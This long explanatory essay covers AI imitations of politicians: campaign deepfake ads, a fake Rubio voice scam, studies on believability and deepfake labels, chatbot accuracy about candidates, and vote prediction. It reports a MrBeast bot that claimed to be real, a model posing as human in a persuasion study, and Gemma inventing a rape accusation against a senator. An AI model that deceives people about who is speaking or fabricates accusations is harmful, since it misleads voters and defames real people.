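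The site has displayed a notice, quoted in Taipei Times (2023), that reads "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" This is more useful than a bare statement that AI wrote the text, because it warns users not to rely on the content. But a character can contradict the notice. For *Meta's new AI chatbots are already getting weird — and horny*, Bradley tried user-made bots on AI Studio, a similar service from Meta, and found an imitation of the YouTube star MrBeast that assured her it was "the real deal!" Meta removed the bot when she asked about it, because the company barred unauthorized bots of living public figures and politicians.

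User-made Trump bots also appeared on AI Studio. After an NBC News investigation, Meta removed the accounts NBC had identified but left up others resembling the same people, according to ARPU's *Meta's AI Chatbot Tool Abused to Create Bots Depicting Hitler*. Futurism reports that Meta claimed to review every bot before it went live. A bot that insists it is the real person undermines the understanding that role-play depends on, even if it fools few people.

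The New York Times' *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025) describes a tool, developed over two years, that lets Central Intelligence Agency analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. Analysts already combined spies' reports with public information to write profiles that could predict what a leader would do, and the chatbot now helps with this work. The leaders presumably did not agree to it, but the imitation deceives no one, because the analysts know they are questioning software and no voter is listening.

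The CIA's chatbot could still be wrong about the leaders it imitates. An analyst who spends an afternoon with a fluent, plausible virtual president may come to trust its predictions more than the underlying intelligence warrants. Nover points out in *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?* that the CIA gave no details of the underlying technology, any contractors involved or its security measures. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how good the imitations are. If a briefing quoted the virtual president without identifying the source, a minister could mistake the remark for something the real president had said.

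### Real words, invented performances

In October 2025, during a federal government shutdown, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's campaign arm for Senate races, released a 30-second video of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader. In it, a realistic imitation of Schumer repeats "Every day gets better for us" and grins. Schumer had said this to the politics site Punchbowl News, which published only the text. According to NPR's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025), he went on to explain that Democrats had prepared for a fight over health care and that their opponents had expected them to submit "in a day or two".

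In context, Schumer was boasting about tactics, which voters might reasonably dislike. The video leaves out his explanation and adds real footage of military service members queuing at a food bank, so he seems to be enjoying other people's hardship. It ends on a close-up of a wide grin, which Associated Press (2025) describes as artistic licence.

"These are Chuck Schumer's own words," Joanna Rodriguez, the committee's communications director, told NPR. She said the video let voters "see and hear how proud he is of his shutdown". That second remark shows the weakness of her defence, because although the words were Schumer's, the committee had generated the face and voice that conveyed the pride. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at the University of California, Berkeley, said the committee could have put the quotation over a picture of Schumer, as campaigns often do. Reporters at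 two right-leaning publications, the *Washington Free Beacon* and the *Washington Examiner*, also objected.

The video spread widely despite the controversy. NOTUS reports that it had almost 500,000 views on X by the afternoon of its release, while the committee's earlier AI advertisements had drawn a few thousand.

The committee's next big target was James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas. Its 85-second video from March 2026 shows a lifelike Talarico reading his old social media posts aloud. Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions*, confirms that the posts were real but the footage was fake. Most of the posts were from 2021 and were about race, religion and transgender people. In a 2013 post, he recalled attending a Planned Parenthood march as a teenager.

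The imitation also adds remarks between the posts. The NRSC's published transcript includes "So true, so true", "Oh I love this one too!" and "Should have been a preacher". Dale, in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*, found no evidence that Talarico had made such comments. The remarks have him endorse the posts again. A voter in 2026 could well want to know whether Talarico still stood by what he wrote in 2021, and the NRSC answered that question on his behalf.

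The video distorts one of Talarico's posts through selective quotation, which doesn't require AI. After a spate of mass shootings against minorities, Talarico had written that "radicalized white men" were the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat, as Common Dreams' *'This Should Be Illegal'* (2026) explains. A second narrator in the video repeats only the words "White men". The committee's press release also drops "radicalized" from its summary of the post.

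A person familiar with the committee's thinking told Dale that the committee had merely "visualized" Talarico's real words, "within all legal and ethical parameters". The person had no comment on the words the committee had made up. Rodriguez said that Democrats were panicking after hearing what Talarico had said. Her argument does not apply to the invented praise, which is the part most likely to make him look foolish. It would be sound if the video contained only the posts, which voters are entitled to hear about however old they are.

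The committee could also point to its label. The words "AI GENERATED" appear in a bottom corner for about three seconds near the start, then in smaller, fainter letters for more than a minute, and more clearly for the last five seconds. A narrator introduces the video as a "dramatic reading". Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, saw the disclosure as a sign that campaigns were starting to use synthetic media openly. Farid, an expert in this kind of forgery, did not notice the label when he first watched the video. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told Common Dreams that it was "all but invisible" and more like an admission of wrongdoing than an attempt at transparency.

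A larger label would have solved only part of the problem. Viewers who miss "AI GENERATED" may think Talarico read his posts to a camera. Those who see it may conclude that the posts are fake too, which is also wrong. An honest label would have had to state that the posts were real and that the committee had written the comments between them.

Later advertisements kept less and less of what their targets had said. In June 2026 a conservative group, Citizens for Sanity, showed Talarico in a dress singing a version of "My Favorite Things" in which he celebrates "changing the gender of all your offspring". The law gives parody wide protection, and few viewers can have thought that he really sang it. But people can recognize a parody and still believe what it implies about a politician's positions. Tuquero found the lyric misleading because Talarico had said that month that he opposed gender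 reassignment surgery for minors.

Ken Paxton, Talarico's Republican opponent, then released an advertisement in which an AI Talarico defaces a Bible with crayon and says, "let there be six genders". *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports that the advertisement combined Talarico's remarks about sex, God and Christianity and altered some of the wording. This makes it harder to check than the committee's video, because a viewer who looks up the words will find something similar but not the same. Kreps told Walker that Paxton would probably have done better to use only the real quotations.

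Stacy Garrity, the Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania, released an advertisement in which an AI version of Governor Josh Shapiro says that he fast-tracked data centres "right after they handed me $5 million in political contributions". The advertisement invents this confession rather than altering a real quotation. The AI version of Shapiro also says that AI made the advertisement, so cropping the picture would not remove the disclosure. If Garrity had made the accusation in her own voice, voters would have known whose claim it was and whom to ask for evidence. A spokesman for Shapiro called the advertisement "cheap" and "dishonest".

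By 11 October 2026, campaigns and their allies had spent $137 million on 220 AI-generated ads, most of them Republican, according to Wesleyan Media Project figures reported in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026). Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) reports that most of the ads did not tell voters they contained AI material. Democrats have used the technology too. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, posted a fictional video of Trump and senior officials crying in handcuffs, though Dale notes that much of Newsom's AI material was clearly satirical.

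### A false secretary of state

In the summer of 2025 someone impersonated Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. The recipients included three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress, according to a State Department cable quoted by CBS News (*"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*, 2025). The department thought the impostor probably wanted access to information or accounts. One official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were "not very sophisticated" (*Impostor uses AI to impersonate Rubio and contact foreign and U.S. officials*, 2025).

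The false Rubio was a fraud because it misled people about who was speaking, and it would have been one even if everything it said had matched Rubio's published policies. DonBot was wrong about Beyer's endorsement, but its audience knew that it was a bot, so accuracy is a poor guide to what counts as fraud. Lack of permission and realism don't set the false Rubio apart either. Beyer, Schumer and Talarico had not agreed to their imitations, and the committee's Talarico was convincing enough to impress a forensic expert.

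The impostor's scheme could work only if the recipients believed that Rubio was writing to them. DonBot didn't depend on anyone mistaking it for the real person, and the CIA's tool would be useless to an analyst who made that mistake. The attack videos fall in between, because they can damage Talarico or Schumer even among viewers who know the footage is fake, but they do more damage among viewers who don't. The people who stood to gain from this also decided how faint to make the label.

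Imitating an official who speaks for a government can cause trouble even if nobody is fooled. The State Department warned all its embassies and consulates about the Rubio imitation, and a second official said the department had thought it prudent to advise foreign governments too. Genuine messages from Rubio then went to people his own department had told to be suspicious. Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, described a similar problem to Walker. His main fear about AI-made media was that someone would dismiss a real recording as fake, and he worried less that a fake would dupe people.

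A few months before the false messages, a fake video showed Rubio saying he wanted to cut off Ukraine's access to Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service. Ukraine's government had to rebut it.

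## Do people believe AI imitations of politicians?

People often believe written AI imitations of politicians, even without a cloned voice or video. In 2024, Herbold and colleagues showed British adults AI-written answers under the names of real *Question Time* guests, and people rated these answers as more authentic than what the guests had actually said.

### The *Question Time* experiment

The researchers collected 520 answers given by 112 panellists in thirty episodes from 2020 and 2021. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then answered the same questions in the role of each panellist, using only its training and a short Wikipedia biography. The 948 participants, a representative sample of British adults, knew that the material came from the programme but not that a machine had written some of it. One group saw one answer at a time with the speaker's name, another compared the real answer and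 the imitation side by side, and a third saw single answers with the speaker's biography.

Herbold and colleagues measured the gap with Cohen's d, the difference between two average ratings divided by their standard deviation (how widely the ratings vary). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. When people saw one answer at a time, they rated the imitations as more authentic than the real answers, with a d of 0.66. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen imitation would outscore a randomly chosen real answer about 68 per cent of the time. The advantage fell to 0.28 when people had the biography. It was 0.22 when they compared the two answers directly, but that figure is not strictly comparable with the others because it measures how far the average preference was from neutral.

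The imitations did much better on coherence and relevance, with effect sizes (d) above 1.2 for both when people saw them alone. The University of Passau, where Herbold works, announced that participants "overwhelmingly" rated the imitations as more authentic, coherent and relevant. "Overwhelmingly" is fair for coherence and relevance but too strong for authenticity.

To check whether people would accept anything that looked like a transcript, the researchers put real answers under the name and biography of a different, randomly chosen panellist. People rated these answers as less authentic than correctly attributed ones (d = 0.46) and less authentic than the imitations (d = 0.71), so they paid some attention to who was supposed to be speaking. But 0.46 is a modest drop for a swap that could give a minister's answer to an actor. Many participants evidently had only a vague idea of what a particular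 panellist would say, which makes it easier to pass off a fake answer as real.

Half of the imitations differed in content from the real answers, but people did not find them less authentic. The correlation between similarity and perceived authenticity was −0.16, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one, so imitations that strayed further seemed, if anything, slightly more authentic. Annette Hautli-Janisz, one of the researchers, called this particularly problematic because someone could use such answers to mislead the public about a speaker's views.

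However, an answer can differ in content without taking the other side. For the journal version of the study, *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (2026), Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues read 50 of the 255 dissimilar pairs themselves. In 21 pairs, both answers addressed the question without taking different sides. In 16, one answer dodged the question, nearly always the human's. In the remaining 13, the model took a different position from the real speaker. The researchers extrapolate this to about 13 per cent of all the imitations, but with so few cases, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 8 to 19 per cent. Even at the lower end, an imitation of Senator Vale would regularly give her a position she had argued against, and most readers would not notice.

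### How far the result goes

The comparison favoured the model, which produced about 200 tidy words, while the panellists were speaking off the cuff on television. Herbold acknowledged to 404 Media, for *Scientists Asked AI to Impersonate 112 Public Figures*, that "the setting was a bit unfair" and said he had expected the model to do better on coherence. The authenticity result surprised him. The tidiness of the model's answers may also explain part of that result, if people assume that a well-known politician would not ramble. A fairer test would compare the imitations with press releases or newspaper columns, which politicians and their staff have had time to polish.

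This matters less than it might seem for the risk of forgery, though. Even if the imitations had only tied with the real answers, a false quotation would still have had a good chance of passing as real.

A more serious limit is that the researchers defined authenticity partly as the degree to which the speaker could have made the remark. A high score may therefore mean only that the remark sounded like the speaker, not that participants believed she said it. Participants also had no reason to be suspicious, since the researchers had told them that everything came from the BBC, and they had nothing to lose by being wrong. By contrast, someone who sees a startling quotation from a senator online may search for it.

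Only half of the panellists were politicians. The others included journalists, business people, doctors and writers, about whom the public may have weaker expectations. Among people who knew the speaker fairly well, the differences in authenticity were no longer statistically significant. The researchers attributed this to the smaller sample, because the ratings were distributed almost as before. That is plausible, but it is still unclear whether a politician's staff, opponents or keenest supporters would be fooled. *IMPersona*'s design could help to answer this. Its participants, some of whom knew the imitated person better than others, held three-minute conversations before judging whether they were talking to the real person. However, the people imitated were not politicians, and a conversation gives people more chances to spot an imitation than a single answer does.

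The ratings were also noisy. Most answers had only two raters in each part of the experiment, and the ratings' consistency (Cronbach's alpha) never exceeded 0.55, while researchers often look for at least 0.7. Such noise would tend to weaken a preference for the imitations, so it is unlikely to have created one. It could have hidden a link between similarity and authenticity, but the correlation was slightly negative, so better measurement would probably not show that people rated more accurate imitations as more authentic.

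The journal version, published in July 2026, uses the same ratings from June 2024, so it is not a replication. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a current model. *Digital Avatars* (2024) compared imitations of Donald Trump and Joe Biden with their real answers to 17 questions from a 2020 debate, but its judges seem to have been AI personas with descriptions such as "an American voter", so it is poor evidence about actual American voters. A newer model given a politician's speeches should be at least as convincing as GPT-4 Turbo was with one paragraph from Wikipedia.

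Herbold and colleagues also did not tell the model what position to take. They note that others still need to test whether imitations written to promote a chosen agenda remain believable. A hostile campaign would want a particular damaging sentence in the politician's style, and readers may be more likely to doubt a sentence that is more damaging.

*Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues, 2024) reports how believable people found statements invented for Biden. "Americans should be wearing masks until at least 2023" was rated fairly believable, especially by Republicans. "Sometimes you have to lie through your teeth to get elected" got low ratings from everyone. The participants already knew that the statements were fake, so the ratings do not show how many people would otherwise have believed them. They suggest that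 a forger would be more convincing if they exaggerated a politician's known views than if they invented a confession, and that the politician's opponents would be the easiest to convince.

### Do people remember a label?

Tenhundfeld and colleagues mainly studied memory. They showed 204 people about fifty short clips of Biden, some real and some deepfakes, with a label under each clip. They then listed the statements and asked whether each had come from a real clip or a deepfake. People correctly remembered 93.8 per cent of the fakes as fake and 84.2 per cent of the real clips as real.

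These are high scores, but the test was easy. Participants, whose average age was under 22, took it in the same session, with only some questionnaires in between. The fakes were crude: the researchers had animated still photographs and used a phone app to change one researcher's voice into Biden's. Every participant saw labels, so the study can't show how many fakes people would have spotted by common sense alone. One fake had Biden calling for Texas to leave the union, which few people would need a label to recognise as false. People who found the fake statements more believable were also worse at telling the two kinds apart, which matters because believable fakes most need labels.

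The study's title also slightly overstates the finding. People who disliked Biden did better in a statistical model that included many traits, but the difference was not significant when the researchers simply compared groups by their opinion of him.

People were more than twice as likely to misremember a real clip as fake as they were to misremember a fake clip as real. When a politician has been the target of deepfakes, labels may therefore lead some voters to doubt things she did say. This doubt may benefit her if she regrets a remark.

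### Do people discount what they know is fake?

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether a deepfake can still change what people think when they remember that it was fake. Their video appears to show a fictional local official, John Carter, secretly filmed in a bar admitting that he took a bribe. Some participants first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video".

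The warning reduced the video's influence but did not eliminate it. In the second of three experiments, 86.5 per cent of those who saw the fake without a warning concluded from it that Carter was guilty, against 47.1 per cent of those who had read the warning. Among people who saw a version with the confession drowned out by slot machine noise, the figure was about 10 per cent. Some people presumably did not believe the warning, but in the first experiment, more than half of the 52 people who had read it and agreed that the video was fake still relied on the video to find Carter guilty.

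This result may not carry over directly to real politicians. Carter doesn't exist, and participants had almost nothing else to judge him by. Some may have treated the confession as part of a story the researchers wanted them to complete, and Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule this out. Voters judging a real governor can also consider her record and her denials, and they have loyalties that could lead them to dismiss the fake or to keep believing it.

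Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran a larger test with a cleaner comparison. They gave 1,250 people in Britain a written account of a hit-and-run in which a fictional politician, Christian Whittaker, only complained about the state of the road. Four-fifths then watched a deepfake witness say she had seen Whittaker at the wheel. A warning that the video was a deepfake and its content "likely to be false" considerably reduced belief in his guilt, but people who read the warning still thought him guiltier than those who never saw the video. This case was also fictional, and the fake showed an accuser instead of the politician. Still, both teams found that a clear warning reduced the fake's effect without eliminating it.

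These warnings were also much better than the ones voters usually get. They appeared before the video and used plain words, and Spearing and colleagues kept theirs on screen for at least five seconds. A faint label like the one on the Talarico advertisement probably has less effect than the laboratory results suggest.

Vaguer warnings have a drawback of their own. Clark and Lewandowsky showed some people only the message "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". It did not make them more likely to think the video was fake, but it made them less sure of Carter's guilt, even when the video was real. Wrongly labelling the real video as a deepfake cut the share who found him guilty because of it from 89.7 to 65.8 per cent. This supports Nate Persily's fear that people will dismiss real recordings as fake. Campaigns and platforms would do better to label particular fakes than to warn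 voters about deepfakes in general.

The effect of even a specific label depends on who applies it. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* concludes that a warning does not help people see the flaws in a video for themselves, so its success may rest on trust in whoever issued it. If the warning comes from the politician's own party, her opponents may take it as spin. Many of Clark and Lewandowsky's participants seem to have relied more on what they saw than on the warning. When explaining why they thought the video was fake, they mentioned visual defects more often than the warning they had just read. As the defects disappear, people who rely on them will have less evidence that a video is fake.

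### Labels on text

In one study, labeling text as AI-written did not measurably make it less persuasive, although labels might be expected to matter more for text because it has fewer defects to spot. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no author. The arguments moved opinion by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed that by about a tenth of a point compared with no label, with a margin of error of roughly two points either way, even though nearly 95 per cent of those who saw the label believed it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online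 content* (2025) found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that.

Labels on imitations of politicians can still be useful. An argument for paying student athletes is as good or bad as its reasons, whoever wrote it, but a quotation from Senator Vale matters because she said it. A reader who learns that a machine wrote the quotation has lost the only reason to treat it as news about her. None of the messages in the experiment came from a named politician, and the researchers deliberately chose issues on which few people had strong views. The result therefore applies better to a chatbot that argues for a candidate's tax plan than to one that announces how the candidate will vote.

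Texting companies disagree over whether voters should know that they are talking to a bot. Josh Justice of Peerly says a disclaimer defeats the purpose, but he may be wrong, at least for voters who keep talking. Gallegos and colleagues note that in earlier conversational studies, labels made no significant difference to how persuasive the AI was. However, fewer voters may start a conversation if they know it is with a bot. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) studied 1,800 people in each of the United States and Britain and found that average willingness to take part was just below the midpoint of a seven-point scale in both countries.

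### Does it help to speak as the candidate?

Nobody appears to have tested whether a bot wins more votes by speaking as a candidate than by speaking about her. The experiments have studied bots that talk about candidates, although companies sell bots that speak as the candidate.

The best-known of these experiments took place before the 2024 presidential election. David Rand and colleagues matched 2,306 Americans with a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, Nature Asia reports. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris bot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is roughly four times the average effect of the advertisements that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. Later experiments in Canada and Poland found larger effects. About a third of the effect remained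 a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research.

Conversations about issues can also have lasting effects. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued in favour of immigration, sometimes posing as a human and sometimes identifying itself as an AI. With both versions combined, more than half of the initial change in attitudes remained after five weeks.

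However, people who agree to a political conversation for a study are attentive. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment with 4,423 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week on a chat platform. The covert persuasion had little effect on their political views. A bot that argues openly for a candidate may do better, but a voter who answers a campaign text while making dinner is unlikely to give it six minutes of full attention.

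Saying "I" may not make a bot much more persuasive. Supplying factual information was one of the strongest predictors of success for the bots that argued for Trump or Harris, and a bot can supply the same facts in the third person. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was worse at correcting economic misconceptions when people thought it was biased, and a bot that claims to be the candidate looks very partisan. However, a voter may find "I will keep your hospital open" a warmer and firmer promise than "she says she will keep it open".

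Election results cannot settle whether people believe AI imitations of politicians. *Synthetic political actors* records 179 votes for AI Steve, a candidacy built around a chatbot, and 154,638 for Takahiro Anno in Tokyo, but the two campaigns differed in many ways besides their software.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give one model a consenting candidate's platform, have it speak as the candidate ("I") to half of the voters and about her ("she") to the rest, and compare how far each group moved towards her. They should also ask the voters a month later what the candidate had promised. Even if both versions won her the same number of votes, voters who had talked to the first-person one might be more likely to remember its mistakes as her promises.

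## How accurately can a model say what a politician thinks?

How often a model gets a politician wrong depends on the task. If it reports a documented position, such as Senator Vale's vote two years ago to cap crop-insurance subsidies, anyone can check the report against the record. If it predicts how she will vote on the new farm bill, anyone can check the prediction once she votes. If it speaks at length in her character, most of its sentences will match nothing she has ever said, so nobody can judge them individually as right or wrong.

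### Reporting a documented position

Models report positions well when they are given a clear source. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash on the 2025 national elections in Germany and the Netherlands. They used two popular voting guides, Wahl-O-Mat and StemWijzer, in which each party agrees or disagrees with a list of proposals and explains why. Each model received a party's explanation and a question about the party's position. Three smaller models then answered yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it captured the position, added unsupported claims, softened the party's language or sounded surer than the evidence allowed.

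With clear evidence, the models scored 97 per cent on the German questions. Burying the relevant passage among four similar but irrelevant ones made almost no difference. The score fell to 86 per cent when the researchers removed the passage, to 85 when they made it vague, and to 80 when they added a conflicting passage from another party. (The scores combine accuracy with tone and confidence, so 80 per cent does not mean that a fifth of the answers misstated the position.)

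The conflicting passages resemble the record of a politician who has changed her mind. Suppose Vale had voted against a subsidy cap in her first term and for one later. A search would return both votes, and a good answer would give both with their dates. A model that associates her party with opposition to such caps may present the older vote as her position. Peters and colleagues found signs of this association, since the models' failures shifted when the party labels changed.

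Voters seldom give a chatbot the right document, and chatbots are less accurate when they have to find it themselves. Before Scotland's parliamentary election in May 2026, the think tank Demos put questions to five services on a single day. Local Government Lawyer lists them as ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Google AI Overviews, Grok and Replika, and says their reliability varied significantly. More than a third of the answers were inaccurate, according to The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026). Some misstated candidates' positions, and others made up financial scandals. BBC Wales also found wrong policy details in its own test that spring, according to the BBC's *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice in run-up to election*.

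A chatbot can also describe the wrong person's views. In October 2026 The Washington Post asked six popular chatbots to make voter guides for addresses in every US county. Schaul and Duncan (2026) report in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* that 48 per cent of the guides did not say which congressional district the address was in, and that 22 per cent of the rest named the wrong one. Claude told a voter in Wyoming that Curt Meier and Ana Cordova were competing for the Senate, when Meier was running for state treasurer and Cordova for superintendent of public instruction. The test did not cover candidates' positions, but even an accurate summary of a politician's views does not help voters fill a seat that the politician is not running for.

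A question with a false premise can also mislead a model. If a user asks "Why did Vale vote against the cap?", the model should say that she voted for it. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) tested several models with loaded questions about German parties. GPT did best on questions about the far-right AfD, but even when it had a strong and correct belief about the matter, it corrected the false claim only 57 per cent of the time. When its knowledge was weak, it was also more likely to reject misinformation about the AfD than about other parties, so it seems to have reacted partly to the party's name.

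Researchers have often asked models for their own political opinions, but a model can lean left and still describe a conservative's platform correctly. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026) separates a model's opinions from its accuracy about other people's, and checks models against 4,788 documented positions of 64 German parties. Raw scores on this set need a baseline, because a model that always answered "agree" would get 47.5 per cent of the positions right.

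### Candidates who write for chatbots

Dustin Lloyd, a Democrat seeking a seat in Missouri's state legislature, found that chatbots gave only basic facts about him and omitted his focus on small businesses. When someone asked a chatbot whom to support in the primary, it recommended his opponent, Tanya Lakins, for her focus on small businesses. The New York Times reports that after Lloyd published a question-and-answer page about himself on his campaign website, the chatbots connected his personal history to his policies, and the one that had recommended Lakins suggested him instead.

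Lloyd had used CampSight, a tool from the progressive group Run for Something that checks what chatbots say about a candidate. Its users include a candidate for the board of the Denver area's transit district, whose race the chatbots did not recognise. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) reports that he got profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an online election reference, so that the site would list the race. This helped his opponents and the voters as much as it helped him.

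Consultants now sell more ambitious versions of the service as generative engine optimisation. One firm, Visigent, pitched one to the campaign of Mike Minogue, the Republican challenger to the governor of Massachusetts. *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, an October 2026 Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, describes the pitch slides. Visigent proposed hundreds of policy pages written for chatbots, paid placements on websites the chatbots already cite, and posts on Reddit. It would then track the chatbots' answers and keep changing the material until the answers reflected Minogue's platform. His campaign did not respond to requests for comment.

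Some of this is good record-keeping. A dated page that sets out Vale's position on crop insurance gives a chatbot something to cite and leaves it less to guess. But the page is also Vale's account of herself, and a chatbot that repeats it in the third person can make it look like an independent summary. Paid placements make this worse, because several websites may seem to agree when they all draw on one campaign's text. The research company Caucus AI found that new material on Wikipedia could reach a chatbot's answer in about 12 minutes, which leaves little time for another editor to object. Its founders also noticed that three chatbots quoted the slogan of Mary Peltola, a Senate candidate in Alaska, "Fish. Family. Freedom." The quotation was correct, but a voter would learn very little from it about her position on fishing quotas.

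Opponents and foreign influence operations can use the same methods, and the voter's own settings affect which sources a model cites. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, ran 3,000 trials in which six models answered questions about the 2026 midterms from fixed search results. Only the stored notes about the user changed. A note that the user preferred a certain publisher raised that publisher's chance of appearing among the first three citations by 33 to 39 percentage points. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media shifted citations toward right-leaning sources and increased citation of sources that spread misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 points. Two neighbours who ask the same question about Vale could therefore get answers based on different sources.

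### Misquotations and a false accusation

Readers expect a quotation to be more exact than a summary, because quotation marks mean that the words are the speaker's own. In February 2025 the BBC published a test of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on questions about the news. Of the quotations that the assistants attributed to BBC articles, 13 per cent were either altered or missing from the cited article. A larger study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union that October found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of answers. Those assistants are now more than a year old, and newer ones may well misquote less. But small changes are hard to spot. Vale told her committee that "big operations can carry their own risk". Changing "can" to "must" would turn an observation about farm finances into a demand.

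Models may also report a politician's opinion without saying whose it is. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found that models answering questions about documents seldom invented facts or numbers but often presented opinions as facts. In one case, a model turned a senator's opinion at a hearing into an uncontested statement about the dangers of TikTok. This does the senator no obvious harm, but it misleads readers by making a contested view look settled.

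The best-known complaint from a sitting senator concerned an invented event. In October 2025, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about Gemma, a family of Google models that developers can download. When asked whether Blackburn had been accused of rape, Gemma gave a detailed account of an accusation during a 1987 campaign for the state senate. Nobody had made such an accusation, and the campaign was in 1998. Blackburn wrote that the links Gemma gave as evidence led to error pages or unrelated articles.

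Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models, but kept it available to developers. The company said it had never meant Gemma to answer factual questions from the public. That is a reasonable account of the model's purpose, and a small model without a search tool is a poor source on anyone's past. But the explanation would not help a politician whose constituents had read the answer. The question already contained the accusation, and the model added a date and a story. Blackburn called the answer defamation.

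### Predicting a vote

Votes provide the best evidence of how well a model can predict a position that a politician has not taken, because researchers can hide the result and see whether the model gets it right. Kreutner and colleagues tested this on 27,770 individual decisions from 47 important European Parliament votes in 2024. Their prompts told the model to adopt a member's identity. One version listed the member's name, gender, age, birthplace, country, European group and national party, and another gave a summary of the member's Wikipedia page. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters did best, reaching a weighted F1 score of 0.793 when it was given the short list and reasoned in writing before it voted.

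F1 combines two measures, precision and recall, for each kind of vote. For votes against, precision is the share of the model's "against" predictions that were correct, and recall is the share of actual votes against that the model predicted. With precision P and recall R, the formula is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both are high. The weighted score is the average of the F1 scores for votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, weighted by how common each kind of vote was.

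The score of 0.793 is a weighted average of F1 scores, not the share of votes the model got right. It is less impressive than it looks, because about 77 per cent of the real votes were in favour. Someone who always guessed "for" would have a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 1 on those votes, giving an F1 of 0.87, and would score zero on the other two kinds of vote. Their weighted average would be about 0.67 (the researchers give 0.666). The model's score is a little under two-fifths of the way from that baseline to a perfect score.

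With a smaller Llama model, nearly nine-tenths of the improvement came from including the member's national party. The model scored 0.681 with only the member's name, 0.722 with the name and national party, and 0.728 with the whole list.

The models also had their own political lean. When the researchers asked the larger Llama to vote as a plain assistant, it supported all but four of the 47 proposals, which put it closest to the centre-left and liberal groups. It predicted the votes of centre-left and progressive members best and those of members at either end of the political spectrum worst. In another trial, the researchers rewrote the speeches about each proposal to argue the opposite side, and simulated members of the far-left and far-right groups changed their votes much more often than simulated centrists did. The model's default lean seems to have kept the centrists' votes stable,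 while the others followed the speeches they were given. Kreutner and colleagues caution that the rewritten speeches also differed in style and length, which may have affected the votes.

Newer models differ in their political lean. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) had models vote as unnamed members of the US House on 1,221 past measures. On the main partisan scale, the models' positions covered nearly the whole range between the two parties, with GPT 5.4 among the more conservative. As a group, though, the models were liberal on civil rights. A correction for left-wing lean that works for one model could therefore push another too far to the right.

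Predictions for the US Congress have been more accurate. *Political Actor Agent* (Li, Gong and Jiang, 2024) simulated 432 members of the House who served between 2021 and 2024, giving each a profile with party, committees, district, sponsored bills and 20 past votes. The model considered each bill in light of the member's own judgement, the constituents' wishes and the party leaders' line. Simulated leaders voted first, and the rest saw how they had voted. With GPT-4o-mini, the system was right 91 to 92 per cent of the time.

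To test whether the model was just recalling famous politicians, the researchers replaced names and bill numbers with random numbers, and accuracy fell only from 91.8 to 90.8 per cent. Swapping the names of legislators with different views lowered it to 90.1. Removing the past votes lowered it much more, to 83.4. But predictions also got worse when the profile included every available vote instead of a sample of 20, perhaps because the long list obscured the other information.

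The American task is easier in some ways, since there are only two main parties and the model saw how each member had voted before. The study compares the system with five statistical methods, but not with the simple assumption that every member votes with her party. That assumption would do well in a chamber as disciplined as the House, so without that comparison the results don't show how much the model knew about individual members.

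### Rebels, newcomers and changed minds

Party rebels are the hardest politicians to predict and often the ones people most want to know about. In the European study, the model usually predicted the majority positions of the centre-left and progressive groups correctly, so most of its mistakes in those groups involved members who broke with the majority. It simulated nearly as much disagreement within national parties as really occurred, but matching the amount of dissent is easier than identifying the dissenters.

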